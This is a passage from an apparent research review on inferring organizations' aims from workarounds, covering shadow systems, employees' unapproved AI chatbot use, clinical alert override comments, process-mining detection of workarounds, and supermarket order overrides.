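Organizations often install ERP systems partly to gain better control over their data and operations, as Ignatiadis and Nandhakumar (2009) note in *The Effect of ERP System Workarounds on Organizational Control*. Their case study examines how workarounds can reduce that control after the system is in place. A spreadsheet that gets an order out on time but leaves managers unable to trace it may therefore serve one of the organization's aims and damage another.

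A company's response to workarounds can show that it cares about both the workaround and the control it bypasses. Pernsteiner, Drum and Revak (2018), in *Control or chaos*, interviewed employees of a multinational that had installed SAP about ten years earlier, mainly people who used its accounting functions. The company had responded to workarounds by introducing compensating controls, which are extra checks that cover the risk left when staff bypass an existing one. For example, if a sales team keeps its discounts in a spreadsheet, an accountant might compare the spreadsheet with the ledger every month. Many of the company's new checks were manual, and they made it less efficient.

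The company allowed the workarounds and paid for more checks, which suggests that it wanted both the work done and reliable accounts, and that the ERP system as it stood did not provide both. It could have tried a ban if it had cared only about control, and it would have had little reason to pay for the checks if it had cared only about getting the work done. The inference would be weaker if auditors had insisted on the checks or if the company had already tried a ban and failed.

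### Shadow systems beside the official one

*The Relation of Shadow Systems and ERP Systems* (2016) describes an attempt to list every shadow system in selected departments of three companies in Germany and Switzerland, whereas case studies of a single office tend to concentrate on tools that staff have strong feelings about. The researchers found 6 shadow systems at an insurer, 52 at an engineering company, and 41 at an electronics company. They then compared each system's data and functions with those of the company's ERP system.

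| Overlap with the ERP system | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same data and functions | 27 | An inventory tool that a single warehouse worker used |
| Same data, but a function the ERP system lacked | 6 | Software for stamping technical drawings |
| Some of the data or functions | 14 | Benefit reports that insurance staff compiled from the ERP system and other sources |
| Unclear, because the function was not a core part of ERP | 16 | An archive of documents in several languages |
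| None | 36 | Tools for editing graphics and video |

The study interprets any overlap as a sign of weakness in the ERP system. This interpretation is most convincing for the 20 systems in the second and third rows, where staff used official data but needed something more. An insurance employee who has to combine the official summary of benefits with other sources evidently needs more than the summary contains.

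The 27 duplicates are harder to interpret. The ERP system could do the same job, but staff may have found it too slow, never learned to use it, or kept an older tool out of habit. The 36 unrelated tools provide almost no evidence of what the ERP system was for. A manager who counted all 99 tools as evidence of unmet needs in the ERP system would greatly overestimate those needs.

Removing a shadow system can also show how much staff need it. In *Shadow Systems*, Behrens (2009) studied Webfuse, which one faculty at Central Queensland University had built to support its courses. One popular feature uploaded students' final results to the university's ERP system. Without Webfuse, staff had to search the official reports line by line for errors, and a course could have 2,000 results. In August 2003, senior managers heard that Webfuse was giving out inaccurate information and ordered parts of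 it shut down. Academics protested, the report turned out to be a misunderstanding, and the managers reversed the order. The protest was better evidence of how much staff needed Webfuse than its continued existence had been, because protesting took effort.

Management's decisions were less informative about what the university wanted. Faculty managers had formally recognized the Webfuse team, but the central IT division called the system "feral". An IT manager admitted to Behrens that the division would probably not have made Webfuse as successful, because academics' needs had not been a priority there. Then a senior manager left, and the successor was hostile to Webfuse. Interviewees believed this led to the system's transfer to the IT division, which moved members of the support team to other projects.

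The decision about Webfuse therefore seems to have depended on who held a particular job. The managers had a reasonable general concern that a shadow system can become unusable if the one person who understands it leaves. But the Webfuse team had kept its documentation up to date and made sure no member had knowledge the others lacked. Anyone using such a decision as evidence should find out what the managers knew about the system. Behrens, who worked at the university, interviewed 17 people there, including senior managers, IT staff and users.

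### What columns and formulas reveal

An override records disagreement only where the software makes a recommendation. The French template made no recommendation about kinds of miscellaneous expense, so the accountants had nothing to override, but the categories they added recorded a distinction that mattered to someone. An extra spreadsheet column can do the same, and a formula can also show how its author weighs one thing against another.

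Suppose that a warehouse planner has to decide which delayed orders to deliver first after a typhoon. The official software ranks them by how long the customer has waited. The planner's spreadsheet has an additional column for earlier cancellations and uses this invented formula:

priority = days waiting + 4 × earlier cancellations

Order A has waited two days and the warehouse has already canceled it once, so its priority is 6. Order B has waited five days without a cancellation, so its priority is 5. The official software would put B first, but the planner overrides it to put A first.

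The formula gives the weight of cancellations directly. A researcher who saw only the override would first have to guess that cancellations mattered, which is difficult if the official software doesn't record them. If the researcher guessed correctly and called the unknown weight w, the override would show only that 2 + w is greater than 5, so w is greater than 3, with no upper limit. If the planner then left order C, which had waited seven days without a cancellation, ahead of A, 2 + w would have to be less than 7. Together, the two decisions would place w between 3 and 5, assuming that the planner was consistent and considered nothing else.

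The formula is still a specified objective, although a different person wrote it. The planner had ordinary cases in mind, so the formula may give absurd results in others. A customer who cancels her own delivery five times would go ahead of someone who had waited nearly three weeks, which the planner presumably never intended. The weight of 4 may also be a rough guess or come from a predecessor's file. It would help to see when the planner ignored the spreadsheet's ranking, because in those cases the planner overrode their own rule.

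Staff also tend to leave their less respectable preferences out of shared spreadsheets. If they care about which deliveries would let them leave early, that is more likely to show in what they do than in a file their manager can open.

Studies of ERP workarounds have made little use of this kind of evidence. Davison and colleagues learned about the Hong Kong files mainly from interviews and do not report the formulas in them. The study of 99 shadow systems recorded each system's data and functions, which is enough to tell whether a tool duplicates the ERP system but not how its users make trade-offs. With the staff's permission, a researcher could compare old versions of a spreadsheet and ask them why they added a column or changed a weight.

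### Unapproved AI tools

Many employees now use AI chatbots for work they might once have done in a private spreadsheet. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The workplace findings come from more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School, and 58 percent of employees used AI regularly at work. Of the employees who used AI, 70 percent used free public tools and 42 percent used tools from their employer; some used both. Free tools are not necessarily forbidden, but almost half of these employees said they had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. A similar share had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into public tools.

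Such behavior was most common among employees who said their employer had banned generative AI, at 67 percent, compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. Only 6 percent of employees reported a ban. One explanation for the higher figure under a ban is that employees still need AI. But employees without a policy can't break one, which would lower their figure however they used AI, and some employers may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing it. Because the survey covered a single point in time, its results can't separate these explanations.

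The survey also gives reasons to doubt that all this use reflects the needs of the work. About two-thirds of employees in organizations that used AI said it had made work more efficient, but 72 percent of employees who used AI said they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on it, and 66 percent had relied on its output without evaluating it. Almost half of employees worried about being left behind if they didn't use AI. An employee who pastes a report into a chatbot may want to do the job better, finish sooner or avoid looking out of date.

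Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations about unapproved AI for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). All the organizations reported it except one, which had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff mostly used chatbots to draft and summarize documents, find information and write code. Interviewees did not know of anyone secretly running AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision, though they may not have been in a position to know.

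Some of the reasons given for using unapproved tools point to specific gaps. One organization had databases from the 1980s, which made it hard to combine information. Others planned their spending four or five years ahead and could not buy new tools quickly. But staff were also responding to executives' enthusiasm for AI, even when the formal rules had not yet changed. An employee who uses an unapproved tool in such an organization may be following the executives' lead while breaking the organization's rules.

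Many organizations responded by providing an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. If staff had only wanted an approved chatbot, unapproved use should mostly have stopped. It often continued, particularly where people thought the approved tool lacked something or was hard to get. One interviewee instead blamed inertia, because staff had been using ChatGPT before the policies were introduced. An organization could test whether habit or problems with the approved tool explain the continued use by comparing new employees, who have no old habit at that workplace, with those who were there before.

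Some organizations monitor unapproved use to gauge demand for AI. Their logs can show that someone uploaded a file to ChatGPT, but Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that organizations often knew staff were using public AI without knowing what for. Prompts would reveal much more, because people have to describe what they want the AI to do. Organizations rarely see them if employees use personal accounts, and several interviewees warned that strict blocking would push more use onto personal devices. The interviews also describe employees' motives only as senior staff understood them.

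The rules also have a purpose, because these organizations run essential services and may have to show regulators how they reached a decision. If an engineer used an unlogged chatbot to analyze a fault, nobody may be able to reconstruct what data the chatbot received or how it influenced the result. The engineer may need faster analysis even if the organization doesn't want to meet that need with an unlogged chatbot.

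Evidence of an unmet need is stronger when someone can describe the obstacle precisely. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) studied blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI against company rules. One described how hard it was to press a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited in a meeting. That obstacle is specific enough for an employer to fix, with or without AI. Another participant, who sometimes supervised colleagues at a company that had banned the tools, had ignored unauthorized use and expected to keep doing so as long as people used AI responsibly and their work seemed to improve.

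## Override comments and event logs

Observing staff is slow, and staff may behave differently when watched. Hospitals and companies also have the records their software keeps automatically. When a doctor dismisses an alert, the EHR usually stores the time, the alert and any reason the doctor gives. An event log stores the steps in every case, including steps nobody objected to. These records cover months of ordinary work by thousands of people, but they contain only what the software was designed to store, usually for audit or billing.

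### Comments that expose faulty alerts

A student researcher at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, was reviewing overrides and noticed that some comments were angry. One clinician had typed "you are stupid" in reply to a recommendation to prescribe a beta blocker, a type of heart drug. In *Cranky comments*, Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) investigated whether such comments could help find faulty alerts.

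The researchers collected comments from May 2015 to March 2017. In that time, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of those rules drew at least ten comments. For each of the 120, one reviewer checked up to 50 comments against the patients' records and the rule's logic, and a second reviewer then assessed the findings. They called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its stated logic, and improvable if it was not broken but had at least once failed to account for an important fact in the patient's chart.

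Of the 120 rules, 62 were broken and 13 could be improved. These 75 rules make up more than a quarter of all the rules in use. The true share may be higher because nobody investigated the rules with few comments, although a single wrong alert was enough to count a rule as broken.

Three of the faults show what the comments contributed:

| What the rule was for | What clinicians wrote | What was wrong |
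|---|---|---|
| Warning that a patient on digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent test | "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3" | The rule fired when the potassium field held a word, such as "hemolyzed", instead of a number |
| Recommending a beta blocker for coronary artery disease | "He is on beta blocker!" | The rule's list of beta blockers left out carvedilol |
| Reminding clinicians to check blood levels of cyclosporine | "cyclosporine is eye drops!" | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug, and eye drops don't require the test |

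In all three cases, the clinicians seem to have shared the rule's aim. The one who wrote "He is on beta blocker!" was supplying a missing fact, not arguing that heart patients can do without beta blockers. Without the comment, the override could have meant either. The cyclosporine comment also helps to show the limits of the rule's purpose. The rule as written covered everyone who used the drug, though it was meant only for those whose blood levels mattered.

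### The wording of comments and their number

Reading every comment takes time, so Aaron and colleagues tested three ways to rank the rules by how likely they were to be faulty. They counted both broken and improvable rules as malfunctioning.

The simplest method ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. Another ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list suggesting annoyance. For the last, a person labeled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and a naive Bayes classifier trained on those labels then labeled the rest. This kind of program estimates a text's category from how often its words occur in labeled examples. Each rule's score was the share of its comments that the classifier flagged as worth investigating.

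| Ranking method | Malfunctioning rules in the top 20 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts with a comment | 8 | 0.487 |
| Share of comments with "cranky" wording | 16 | 0.723 |
| Share of comments flagged by the classifier | 17 | 0.738 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A random order would score 0.5 and put 12 or 13 malfunctioning rules in the top 20. Ranking rules by how often people commented was therefore no better than chance overall, and worse in the top 20.

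This is probably because clinicians also comment on alerts that work well. Suppose a sound rule and a broken one each fire 1,000 times. The sound rule gets 100 comments, of which 5 are complaints and 95 explain ordinary exceptions, such as a patient who is about to go home. The broken rule gets 40 comments, of which 20 are complaints. In this invented example, the sound rule has the higher comment rate (10 percent against 4), but complaints make up a larger share of the broken rule's comments (50 percent against 5). The wording of comments can therefore help identify a broken rule even when the comment rate is misleading.

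The test probably overstates somewhat how well the wording of comments identifies broken rules. The reviewers found faults by following up comments, so a broken rule whose comments gave no hint of the problem would have counted as sound. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that their methods predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and predict malfunctions only indirectly. Their organization dropped the classifier because comments averaged only 25 characters and staff could read all of them every day. Comments can also expose a rule that has been wrong since it was introduced, which staff would miss if they looked only for sudden changes in how often alerts fire.

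### What people use the comment box for

*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of routinely reading override comments at the same Boston group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Between January 2019 and June 2022, clinicians at the two sites left 623,270 override comments on alerts other than drug warnings. They commented only about 1.3 percent of the times an alert appeared.

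Both sites also put smiling, neutral and frowning faces on each alert, which clinicians could click to give feedback. This produced only 2,639 written comments, but a higher proportion of them were useful suggestions, probably because people knew they were writing to the team that maintained the alerts. A frowning face without a comment was no use to the team, since it could mean anything from a faulty alert to general dislike of the software.

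Two of the researchers sorted a sample of 100 override comments and 100 feedback comments. In the largest group, 22 percent, staff gave a clinical exception or another reason for overriding. In 19 percent they complained that the alert had fired inappropriately, and in 14 percent that it had gone to the wrong person. Some of the rest came from people who had followed the alert, and 5 percent were compliments, so not every comment should be treated as a complaint about the rule.

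Staff can complain clearly about an alert and still misidentify what is wrong with it. When one site introduced a set of sepsis alerts, clinicians kept writing that their patients were not septic. Taken literally, these comments suggest that the alerts were too sensitive, but the team concluded that the main problem was a lack of explanation. It added the risk factors, vital signs and test results that had triggered each alert. The alerts fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found them better. The evidence for this is anecdotal, so some clinicians may have been right that their patients were not septic.

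Another complaint concerned an alert that asked doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" whenever the record lacked one. A doctor at a small community hospital called it unhelpful, and the informatics team learned that this hospital did not assign patients to teams. Its leaders supported turning the alert off there. Their decision is better evidence of the hospital's aims than the comment, but without the comment, perhaps nobody would have asked them.

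Some comments were meant for somebody else. On an alert about metal implants and MRI scans, clinicians wrote notes such as "please discuss with patient", which never reached the MRI staff. The record shows an override and no further action, but a researcher could learn from such a note that the clinician was trying to address the risk by using the comment box to send a message.

### Missing reasons and unkept promises

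Free-text comments on overridden drug alerts were almost useless at two hospitals in Riyadh. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 4.4 million alerts from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors overrode 95.2 percent of them. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the overrides had any free text, and 68 percent of those entries were meaningless, such as "S" or "CCCC", so only about one override in a thousand had a readable comment.

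The menu of reasons was little better. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43 percent of overrides, which only repeats that a doctor overrode the alert, and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for 38 percent. Many doctors had probably stopped taking the question seriously. The system produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients. Almost 80 percent of all alerts were about duplicate drugs, and a doctor could set off several by combining tablets of different strengths into one dose of warfarin.

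This is consistent with the Boston findings, because a few informative comments can expose a broken rule even if most overrides have none. But it also shows that comments come from a small group who chose to write them. These people may be more annoyed, more conscientious or less busy than their colleagues, so an organization can't use the number of comments to estimate how common a motive is.

A specific reason can also be untrue. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied warnings about drug interactions in primary care practices in Boston. The most common reason prescribers gave for overriding a warning was "will monitor as recommended". They gave this reason for 121 of the overrides that the reviewers considered appropriate, but the patients' charts showed that they had ordered the monitoring in only 43 of those cases.

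The other prescribers may have meant what they said and forgotten. Or they may have picked the first acceptable answer to close the window, in which case the reason shows only what they thought the system would accept. The reason is much better evidence of concern for the patient when a test follows it. Slight and colleagues set a time limit for each test, such as three weeks for a clotting test, and a hospital could run the same check on its own records.

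Doctors can also work around an alert's request for an override reason. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, analyzed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Doctors had to accept the alert, give a reason for overriding it, or click "remind me next visit". They chose the reminder 15 percent of the time, and some chose it again at later visits. Samal and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have found the information valuable but lacked time, or may have used the reminder to avoid giving a reason.

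### Override rates and appropriateness

Staff can override an alert and still agree with its aim, because software usually counts an override when someone closes the alert without immediately taking the recommended action. In the kidney disease trial, doctors overrode 60 percent of the alerts, which appeared as soon as they opened a patient's chart. One commented, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Yet doctors who received the alerts placed orders in line with the recommendations more often than doctors who did not, at 49.9 percent against 34.6. Many apparently objected to the timing of the recommendation and followed it later.

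An organization may also want an alert that staff nearly always override. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 kinds of alert at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. The researchers started with counts and trends instead of comments, then asked a panel of more than 30 experts why each of the most overridden alerts existed and why staff overrode it. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

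Eight of the 11 alerts had stable override rates, between 86 and 99 percent. The panel attributed four of these mainly to regulatory requirements, such as prompting nurses to plan a patient's discharge. A nurse may find such an alert a nuisance, while the hospital may want it because a regulator expects a prompt at that point. We could not infer either view from the override rate. The other four had design or timing problems. For example, one reminded doctors to verify a patient's medications if they opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it.

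The remaining three alerts had rising override rates, and a hospital can check what else happened around the time a rate rose. One alert warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, although technical staff found no error or change in the alert. The Mayo Clinic ended universal masking around that time. Interviews also revealed that bedside nurses at the site, many of them new, thought that monitoring isolation was the job of infection-control staff. Infection specialists had wanted the alert as a surveillance list for those staff, and someone later modified it to also interrupt nurses. The recommended solution was to send it silently to infection-control staff only. The nurses' overrides were consistent with the alert's original purpose, but it took interviews to establish this.

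Other researchers have asked whether each override was clinically appropriate given the patient's record. Slight and colleagues judged 158 of 496 overrides inappropriate, most often because the two drugs together could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or another serious reaction. They sampled the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the result does not apply to prescribers in general. At the Riyadh hospitals, two pharmacists considered 244 of 307 sampled overrides appropriate.

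An appropriate override may still have been careless. If 80 percent of alerts are unnecessary, a doctor who dismisses every alert unread will still make appropriate overrides 80 percent of the time. Comparing override rates for more and less important alerts is more informative. The doctors in Riyadh overrode 49 percent of alerts about a newly recorded drug allergy, compared with 95 percent of alerts overall, so they were not dismissing everything. But the pharmacists approved of only 16 of the 37 new-allergy overrides they assessed, the lowest share for any type of alert.

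Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that results varied enormously:

| Type of alert | Overrides judged appropriate, range across studies |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% |
| Dose | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14–57% |

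Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with each other, so the differences between studies must come largely from the alerts, the patients and the criteria each team adopted. Reviewers judged overrides against clinical guidelines and expert opinion. A verdict of "inappropriate" doesn't establish that the doctor wanted something other than the patient's safety, since the doctor may have misread the alert or not read it.

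### Finding workarounds in event logs

Many workarounds involve no alert, so they leave no override comment. Researchers look for them with process mining, a set of techniques that use event logs to reconstruct how work was done. Each log entry records at least an activity, the case it belongs to, and a time. An analyst groups the entries by case, puts them in order, and compares the result with the prescribed procedure, a step called conformance checking.

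Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds*, combined this technique with fieldwork. They had already found 51 workarounds by observing and interviewing staff at five Dutch healthcare organizations. At a sixth, a hospital with about 40,000 admissions a year, they used the official handbook as the prescribed procedure. With a nurse and other hospital staff, they chose eight workarounds that seemed feasible to find in the data and defined a "workaround sign" for each, a pattern in the log that would indicate it. They detected all eight. They then presented the results to eight nurses and surveyed them about their motives, and six replied.

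The eight examples cover deviations in the order, timing, data or person involved, with two of each kind. The table gives one of each.

| Kind | Handbook's rule | Sign in the log | Nurses' explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Order** | Screen patients for malnutrition after admission | Screening comes after arrival but before admission | It saves time on the ward |
| **Timing** | Measure vital signs before 9 a.m. and enter them immediately | The measurement is before 9 but the entry is after 9 | Mornings are rushed, and there are too few portable computers |
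| **Data** | Order a dietician if the malnutrition score is 3 or more | An order follows a score below 3 | The score misses some problems, such as difficulty swallowing |
| **Person** | Nurses may place one-time drug orders only in emergencies | A ward places an unusually large share of such orders | The doctor is unavailable or not prepared to enter the order |

The dietician orders are the most informative about a rule's purpose. The nurses were unlikely to be trying to save work, because ordering a consultation that the software does not recommend takes extra effort. They evidently thought the rule was meant to help patients who have trouble eating, and that the score was an imperfect way to find them. The hospital presumably wants those patients to see a dietician too, so the nurses were not necessarily pursuing an aim that it had left out.

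Early screening serves the rule's purpose as well as the prescribed order does, and perhaps better. But a manager who counted only screenings after admission would conclude that nurses had neglected these patients. Beerepoot and colleagues warn that checking conformity this way can give an incomplete and possibly harmful picture of the work.

The other two signs are less reliable. The software records when a nurse enters vital signs, but the nurse types in the time of measurement. A nurse who measured them at 9:30 and typed 8:00 would leave the same record as one who measured them at 8:00, wrote them on paper, and entered them at 9:30. For drug orders, the log doesn't show whether an order was an emergency, so the researchers compared each ward's share of one-time orders with that of other wards. A ward with unusually sick patients could have a high share because of real emergencies. The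 researchers surveyed nurses about each kind of workaround, not about individual flagged cases, so the survey can't show how many flagged cases were false alarms.

Researchers can also use timestamps to follow a workaround over the years. In *The Emergence and Evolution of Workarounds*, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues (2024) used historical documents to identify incidents that had influenced the use of workarounds. They found that workers seemed to adopt a workaround when they individually needed it, rather than copying it from someone who had discovered it. If that is common, thirty nurses with the same workaround provide more independent evidence than they would if they had copied a colleague. But the physicians in Blijleven's study did pass the hidden comment field workaround on to colleagues, so researchers need to check this case by case.

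### Searching for unknown workarounds

Starting from known workarounds limits a search to what somebody has already noticed. In a later project, van der Waal, van de Weerd and colleagues developed SWORD (Semi-automated WORkaround Detection), a framework that looks for general patterns in an event log. With limited knowledge of how the work was done, they used it to identify 11 types of workaround in two hospital departments. The framework reduces the time experts have to spend, but an analyst still has to separate workarounds from mistakes and legitimate exceptions.

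Weinzierl, Wolf and colleagues automated more of the task with deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers (*Detecting temporal workarounds in business processes*, 2022). According to *Machine Learning in Business Process Management* (Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues, 2024), their method first removes noisy cases with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct typical data. A second network then assigns the remaining cases to classes of workaround.

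The method performed well on four real event logs, and best where the work had few variations and many different activities. Care on a hospital ward varies a great deal from patient to patient, so it may be a harder setting. Removing noise could also discard evidence of an organization's aims, because a rare workaround for an unforeseen problem might look like noise. A network can learn the difference between classes only as well as its training examples represent it. An earlier study by the same team used artificial deviations added to public datasets, according to Beerepoot and colleagues. Finding such deviations reveals little about why real staff deviate.

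*Using process mining for workarounds analysis in context* (2023), a case study of a small or medium-sized company, examined how a company could move from detecting workarounds to making improvements. It compared the official description of the work with a version reconstructed from the data and treated the differences as candidate workarounds. The official descriptions were incomplete, which made it hard to say what counted as a deviation, and people had to interpret the results before the company could learn from them. When a procedure is partly unwritten, an analyst who guesses at the missing rules will find workarounds of rules that never existed.

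### Deciding whether a deviation is desirable

*A Procedural Framework for Assessing the Desirability of Process Deviations* (Grohs, Cordes and Rehse, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding what to do about deviations once an analyst has listed them. The procedure is based on 32 earlier papers, interviews with six practitioners and a discussion with three researchers. The analyst works through up to five questions, stopping as soon as an answer settles what to do.

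| Question | What the analyst considers | Possible verdict | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the log wrong? | Data quality | False alarm | Filter out |
| Is the official model of the work wrong? | Whether the model is correct and suits this work | False alarm | Filter out, and perhaps correct the model |
| Is this a justified exception? | The type of case, and events beyond the organization's control | Exception | Filter out |
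| What is the effect? | Compliance with rules, the outcome, performance and standardization | Neutral | Ignore |
| Is a response worthwhile? | Its effectiveness and its cost | Positive, negative, or not worth a response | Adopt, prevent or ignore |

The first three questions are about individual cases. For the last two, the analyst groups similar deviations and considers their overall effect, including the risk of harm that hasn't happened yet. In one example, a company closes an invoice without recording a payment. Nothing suggests a faulty log, a faulty model or a special kind of invoice. Skipping the step saves time, but the company may never get its money, so the deviation is negative. The company could change the software so that nobody can close an invoice without recording a payment.

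Grohs and colleagues considered including the worker's intent but decided against it. The practitioners they interviewed pointed out that a person with good intentions may not foresee the consequences. Leaving intent out is reasonable if the purpose is to decide what to do about a practice. But the verdict then does not reveal the worker's motive, since a selfish shortcut can save everyone time.

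An analyst can't use the procedure to discover what an organization wants, because answering the fourth question requires already knowing it. The analyst has to know what outcome the work is for in order to judge the effect on it, and how much the organization cares about service speed and compliance in order to weigh faster service against weaker compliance. Grohs and colleagues note that analysts usually discuss such trade-offs with management. A record of those discussions would be useful evidence of the intended objective if it included the reasons for each decision.

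Filtering out exceptions also removes some of the best evidence. The logic of inverse reward design suggests that a written rule is least reliable in situations its author did not foresee, which are often the cases an analyst would label exceptions. One analyst might label the dietician orders exceptions because patients with swallowing problems are a special type of case. Another might say that the official model is wrong because it leaves those patients out. Both would filter out the cases, but only the second is likely to look for a better rule.

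Eight other practitioners tried the procedure on invented companies and found it useful, especially as a reminder to check for false alarms. The test did not measure whether they reached the right verdicts, because the examples were too open to interpretation.

### Mining intentions from logs

Some researchers have tried to infer people's intentions directly from event logs, an approach called intention mining. In *Intention-Oriented Process Model Discovery from Incident Management Event Logs*, Sureka (2015) applied it to 46,616 computer incidents at Rabobank, a Dutch bank. The log contained 466,737 events of 39 kinds, such as assigning an incident to a group or closing it.

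The method uses a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each visible activity comes from an underlying state that nobody can observe. The model has two sets of probabilities, which a program estimates from the sequences in the log:

- the probability of each activity in a given state
- the probability of moving from one state to another

Sureka called the states "strategies". In one, 83 percent of the activities were updates by an operator and 9 percent were communications with a customer. Sureka then dropped the less likely transitions, linked each strategy to a "sub-intention" and used a clustering program to group the sub-intentions into three "intentions".

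These groups are probably not intentions in the ordinary sense. Sureka set the number of states at 12 by a rule of thumb, roughly a third of the number of activities, and acknowledges that this choice affects the result. The three groups also overlap heavily. One contains all 12 sub-intentions, and ten of the 12 belong to more than one group. Nobody asked the bank's staff whether they recognized the results.

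A more accurate model would still not show why operators act as they do. Suppose they usually contact a customer before closing an incident. They may want to make sure the problem is solved, they may want a good satisfaction score, or the software may require it. All three explanations can produce the same sequence, and a hidden Markov model of that sequence does not distinguish among them. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this difficulty, and calling a state "intention" does not add the assumptions needed to resolve it. The model could still help a researcher find common routes through the work to ask staff about.

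### Work on paper and unrecorded reasons

Much of a workaround can take place outside the software. In the vital-signs example, nurses wrote measurements in notebooks and entered them hours later. The log shows the late entry, but not what else was in the notebook or whether a colleague needed the figures in the meantime. If the software had stored only the time of measurement, the log wouldn't have shown even the delay. The Excel files that the Hong Kong warehouse used to reschedule deliveries would not appear in Navision's log, although some of their results might.

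The log may also not show what options staff had. A one-time drug order looks the same whether the doctor was in surgery or had refused to enter it. Sometimes another record can supply this information. For instance, a hospital could match drug orders with the operating schedule to see whether nurses place more of them when the ward's doctors are in surgery.

It is harder to find out why staff acted as they did. The review *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use* describes a proposal to make override access to automated drug cabinets depend on the reason for giving the drug. This could help a hospital find out why nurses bypass the pharmacist's check. But the Riyadh doctors also had a menu of reasons, and a nurse in a hurry may learn which answer opens the cabinet. It may be better to ask a few people about particular overrides soon afterwards, while they still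 remember the patient, and to leave the rest of the staff alone.

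## Statistical models fitted to overrides

When a store manager changes the software's order from ten cases to fourteen, the record contains both numbers, so a researcher can see the direction and size of the disagreement even if nobody typed a reason. Supermarkets produce many such records, and a statistical model can relate the changes to facts about each product. If managers keep changing orders for bulky products but not for small ones, the software may be ignoring a cost.

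### Orders moved to quieter days

In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) looked for such patterns in a supermarket chain. Their data covered orders, shipments and checkout sales for 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores. An automated system aimed at minimizing costs recommended orders, which managers could change.

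Such systems generally follow a rule with three settings, as Potter and Disney (2010) explain in *Removing bullwhip from the Tesco supply chain*. The system reviews each item's stock at regular intervals (R). If stock has fallen below a reorder point (s), it orders a whole number of cases (n), each containing Q units. The reorder point moves with expected demand. In the usual version, the system orders just enough cases to bring stock back up to s:

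n = (s − stock) / Q, rounded up

Stock includes goods already on order. If the reorder point is 30, the store has 10 units and a case holds 12, the system orders two cases.

A rule like this treats each item separately. Before a busy weekend, the reorder points of many items rise together, and staff may have to unpack a large number of cases on the same day. The rule doesn't account for this workload. Van Donselaar and colleagues found that managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones.

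An invented example shows how such a move can reveal a missing cost. Suppose the software plans 40 cases for Wednesday and 100 for Friday, and the manager brings some number of cases, a, forward to Wednesday. Let h be the cost of keeping a case for one extra day, and let k measure how steeply handling costs rise with the day's workload:

total cost = 2h × a + k × (40 + a)² + k × (100 − a)²

If k is zero, as it is in the software, bringing cases forward only adds cost, so the best choice is a = 0. If handling matters, the best choice is a = 30 − h/(2k). A manager who brings 20 cases forward is acting as if h/(2k) were 10, which makes k one-twentieth of h. A researcher who knows what it costs to keep stock can therefore estimate a handling cost that nobody wrote into the system.

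But the manager might have moved the same 20 cases to keep the shelves full on Thursday. Differences between items can separate these two motives in a way that a store's total can't, because some items are a lot of work to unpack and others are likely to lose sales if they run out.

### From predictors to missing costs

Van Donselaar and colleagues therefore used regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with several characteristics at once. The outcome was how far managers advanced an item's orders. The table lists five characteristics that helped to explain it, with a plausible reason for each in the last column. A later study, *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, reused or adapted these measures and describes how most of them work.

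| Characteristic | Measure | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|
| Case size relative to demand | Units in a case divided by average weekly sales | One case of a slow seller can fill the shelf for weeks |
| Net shelf space | Room on the shelf for the item | Staff can shelve early stock at once instead of storing it and handling it again |
| Product variety | Number of other items in the same subgroup | Stores offer many versions when customers don't easily switch, so an empty shelf loses more sales |
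| Demand uncertainty | Size of forecast errors relative to sales | Early stock protects against a surprise |
| Seasonality error | Gap between actual daily demand and the expected weekly pattern | The item may sell out on a day when the software expects little demand |

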